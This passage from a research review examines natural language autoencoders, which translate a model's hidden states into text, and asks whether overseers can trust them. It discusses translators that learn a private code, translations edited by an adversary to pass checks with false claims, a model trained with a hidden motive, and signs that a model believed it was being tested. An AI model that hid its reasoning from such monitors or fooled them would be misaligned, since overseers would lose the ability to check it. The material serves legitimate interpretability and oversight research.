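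"Plausible" here means that a claim is true of the text the model had just read, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use it to mean convincing to people. The experimenters avoid calling the translators' output "false" because it should be judged against what the model was processing, which nobody can observe directly. If a translation mentions dogs when the text is a bread recipe, the model was probably not processing anything about dogs, but the experimenters could not rule it out.

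They suggest two explanations for the high score. The first is that a few true words account for most of it. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly, and the last word carries a lot of information about the hidden state at that position. The second is that the false claims follow a pattern that the re-encoder can learn. If a translator wrote "fire" whenever the text mentioned a guard, the re-encoder could learn to rebuild a state about guards from the word "fire". Both explanations could be true, and the second is the kind of private code that Dingeto found in small models.

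### The paragraph about the last token

Experiments in an earlier LessWrong post, *some observations about nla explanations*, support the first explanation. The post reports translations for 40,000 tokens, produced with the public system for Gemma 3 12B. Nearly all had three parts: the kind of document, a quoted phrase with a comment, and a description of the last token. Removing the first two parts together did not harm the reconstruction much, while removing the last part caused much more error. The replication then trained a translator whose warm start included only the last paragraphs. This translator scored 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the normal one.

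The post attributes this format to the warm-start prompt, in which Anthropic told Claude to end each guess by describing the very end of the text. Every translator learned to do the same. A different prompt might spread the information more evenly.

The last part of a translation may not always matter most. Another post, *nla thought anchors*, found that the first sentence mattered most on school mathematics problems. Other evidence also suggests that much of a typical translation is dispensable. *nla explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a small penalty on length made translations 28% shorter with almost no change in the score.

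The post on Gemma also reports that replacing a paragraph with one from a randomly chosen translation was consistently worse than deleting it. The wrong paragraph can mislead, as a swapped message can, so testing which paragraphs matter by swapping them will overestimate their importance.

For an overseer, where the score comes from matters more than how high it is. Most of the score comes from information about the last token, but an overseer mainly wants to know about the subject and the model's plans. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the translation is right about either.

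### How far the replication generalises

The replication used one fairly small, dated model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number in Anthropic's configuration for that model. Even its normal translator made far fewer plausible claims than the one for Opus 4.6, although the judges and texts differed, so the comparison is not exact. A more capable translator might also be harder to train into making almost entirely false claims. The result does not mean that ordinary translators are as bad, because no developer would start from deliberate falsehoods.

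It does show that the reconstruction score cannot be used to tell a good translator from a bad one. Anthropic's own results support this. Its Opus 4.6 translator scored lower on reconstruction than the replication's normal translator (0.61 against 0.70) but made many more true claims.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) later found the same problem when they retrained translators for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. As the reconstruction score rose, so did a combined measure of unsupported claims and writing faults, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models, so the increase may not occur in every model. Neither result supports the idea that training for reconstruction makes translations more truthful.

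In the translations from Anthropic's four public translators, 76 to 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Yet a language model that read only the translation picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. So a translation can tell a reader a lot about the general subject even when most of its claims are unsupported.

### Attempts to reduce false claims

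Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the re-encoder making only a single guess. Suppose a state could point north, south, east or west with equal probability, and the translation is "east or west". This rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four directions, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the translator gets no reward for a true and useful statement. In their system, Flow-NLA, the re-encoder models the whole range of states that fit the translation, so the system can reward such statements. The table gives the percentage of claims without support in the text.

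| Model | Ordinary training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The translations stayed about as informative as before, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

Bazzani and Mossing added a direct reward for accuracy. A judge compared each translation with the text and its likely continuations, rewarding correct claims and penalising incorrect ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the translator avoided errors by becoming vague. For example, it described an announcement about Korean language courses as an "academic event or presentation announcement". When they trained normally for 500 steps and added the reward only for a final 50, accuracy improved substantially and the translations stayed nearly as specific. The judge ignored claims it could not check, including any about the model's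 inner state, so the method gives no direct reason to trust those claims.

They also found that longer training can make a translator less useful. Reconstruction kept improving, but the translations became worse at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a passage's author had lived. A developer who used the reconstruction score to decide when to stop would train for too long.

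Dingeto's remedy changes the original model. During its training, small added components learn to predict chosen facts from its hidden states, which forces the model to keep those facts easy to read. An independent reader can then check the translation. On a small language model, the reader ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without this training. It did almost as well against translations that an adversary had edited to include false claims while keeping a high reconstruction score. To use this method with agents, the developer would have to retrain the sender and decide in advance which facts to protect.

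### Reading for themes and checking elsewhere

Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that its researchers read the translations for themes rather than single claims and try to confirm what they find by other methods. The figures on truth by type of claim support this approach, which also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

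In another test, an automated auditor examined a model that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with the translator and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This is a real improvement, but the auditor still failed in most attempts.

Šekrst and Geld object that the advice works best where people need it least. Researchers can check a claim about an odd habit against the training data, but they may have nothing comparable for checking a claim about a hidden aim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this difficulty when translations suggested that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. They compared test scenarios with real use, made the test prompts more realistic, and altered the model's internal states to strengthen or weaken the supposed belief. The translations generally changed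 in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would have changed in the same way.

Denamganaï found that the translations never mentioned a hint that had influenced the model's answer. The prompt hinted at the answer to a multiple-choice question, and running the model again without the hint showed whether the hint had caused its answer. A simple probe trained on the hidden states could detect the hint's influence, so the translations left out information that the hidden states contained. Deleting claims from the translations could not have revealed this omission.
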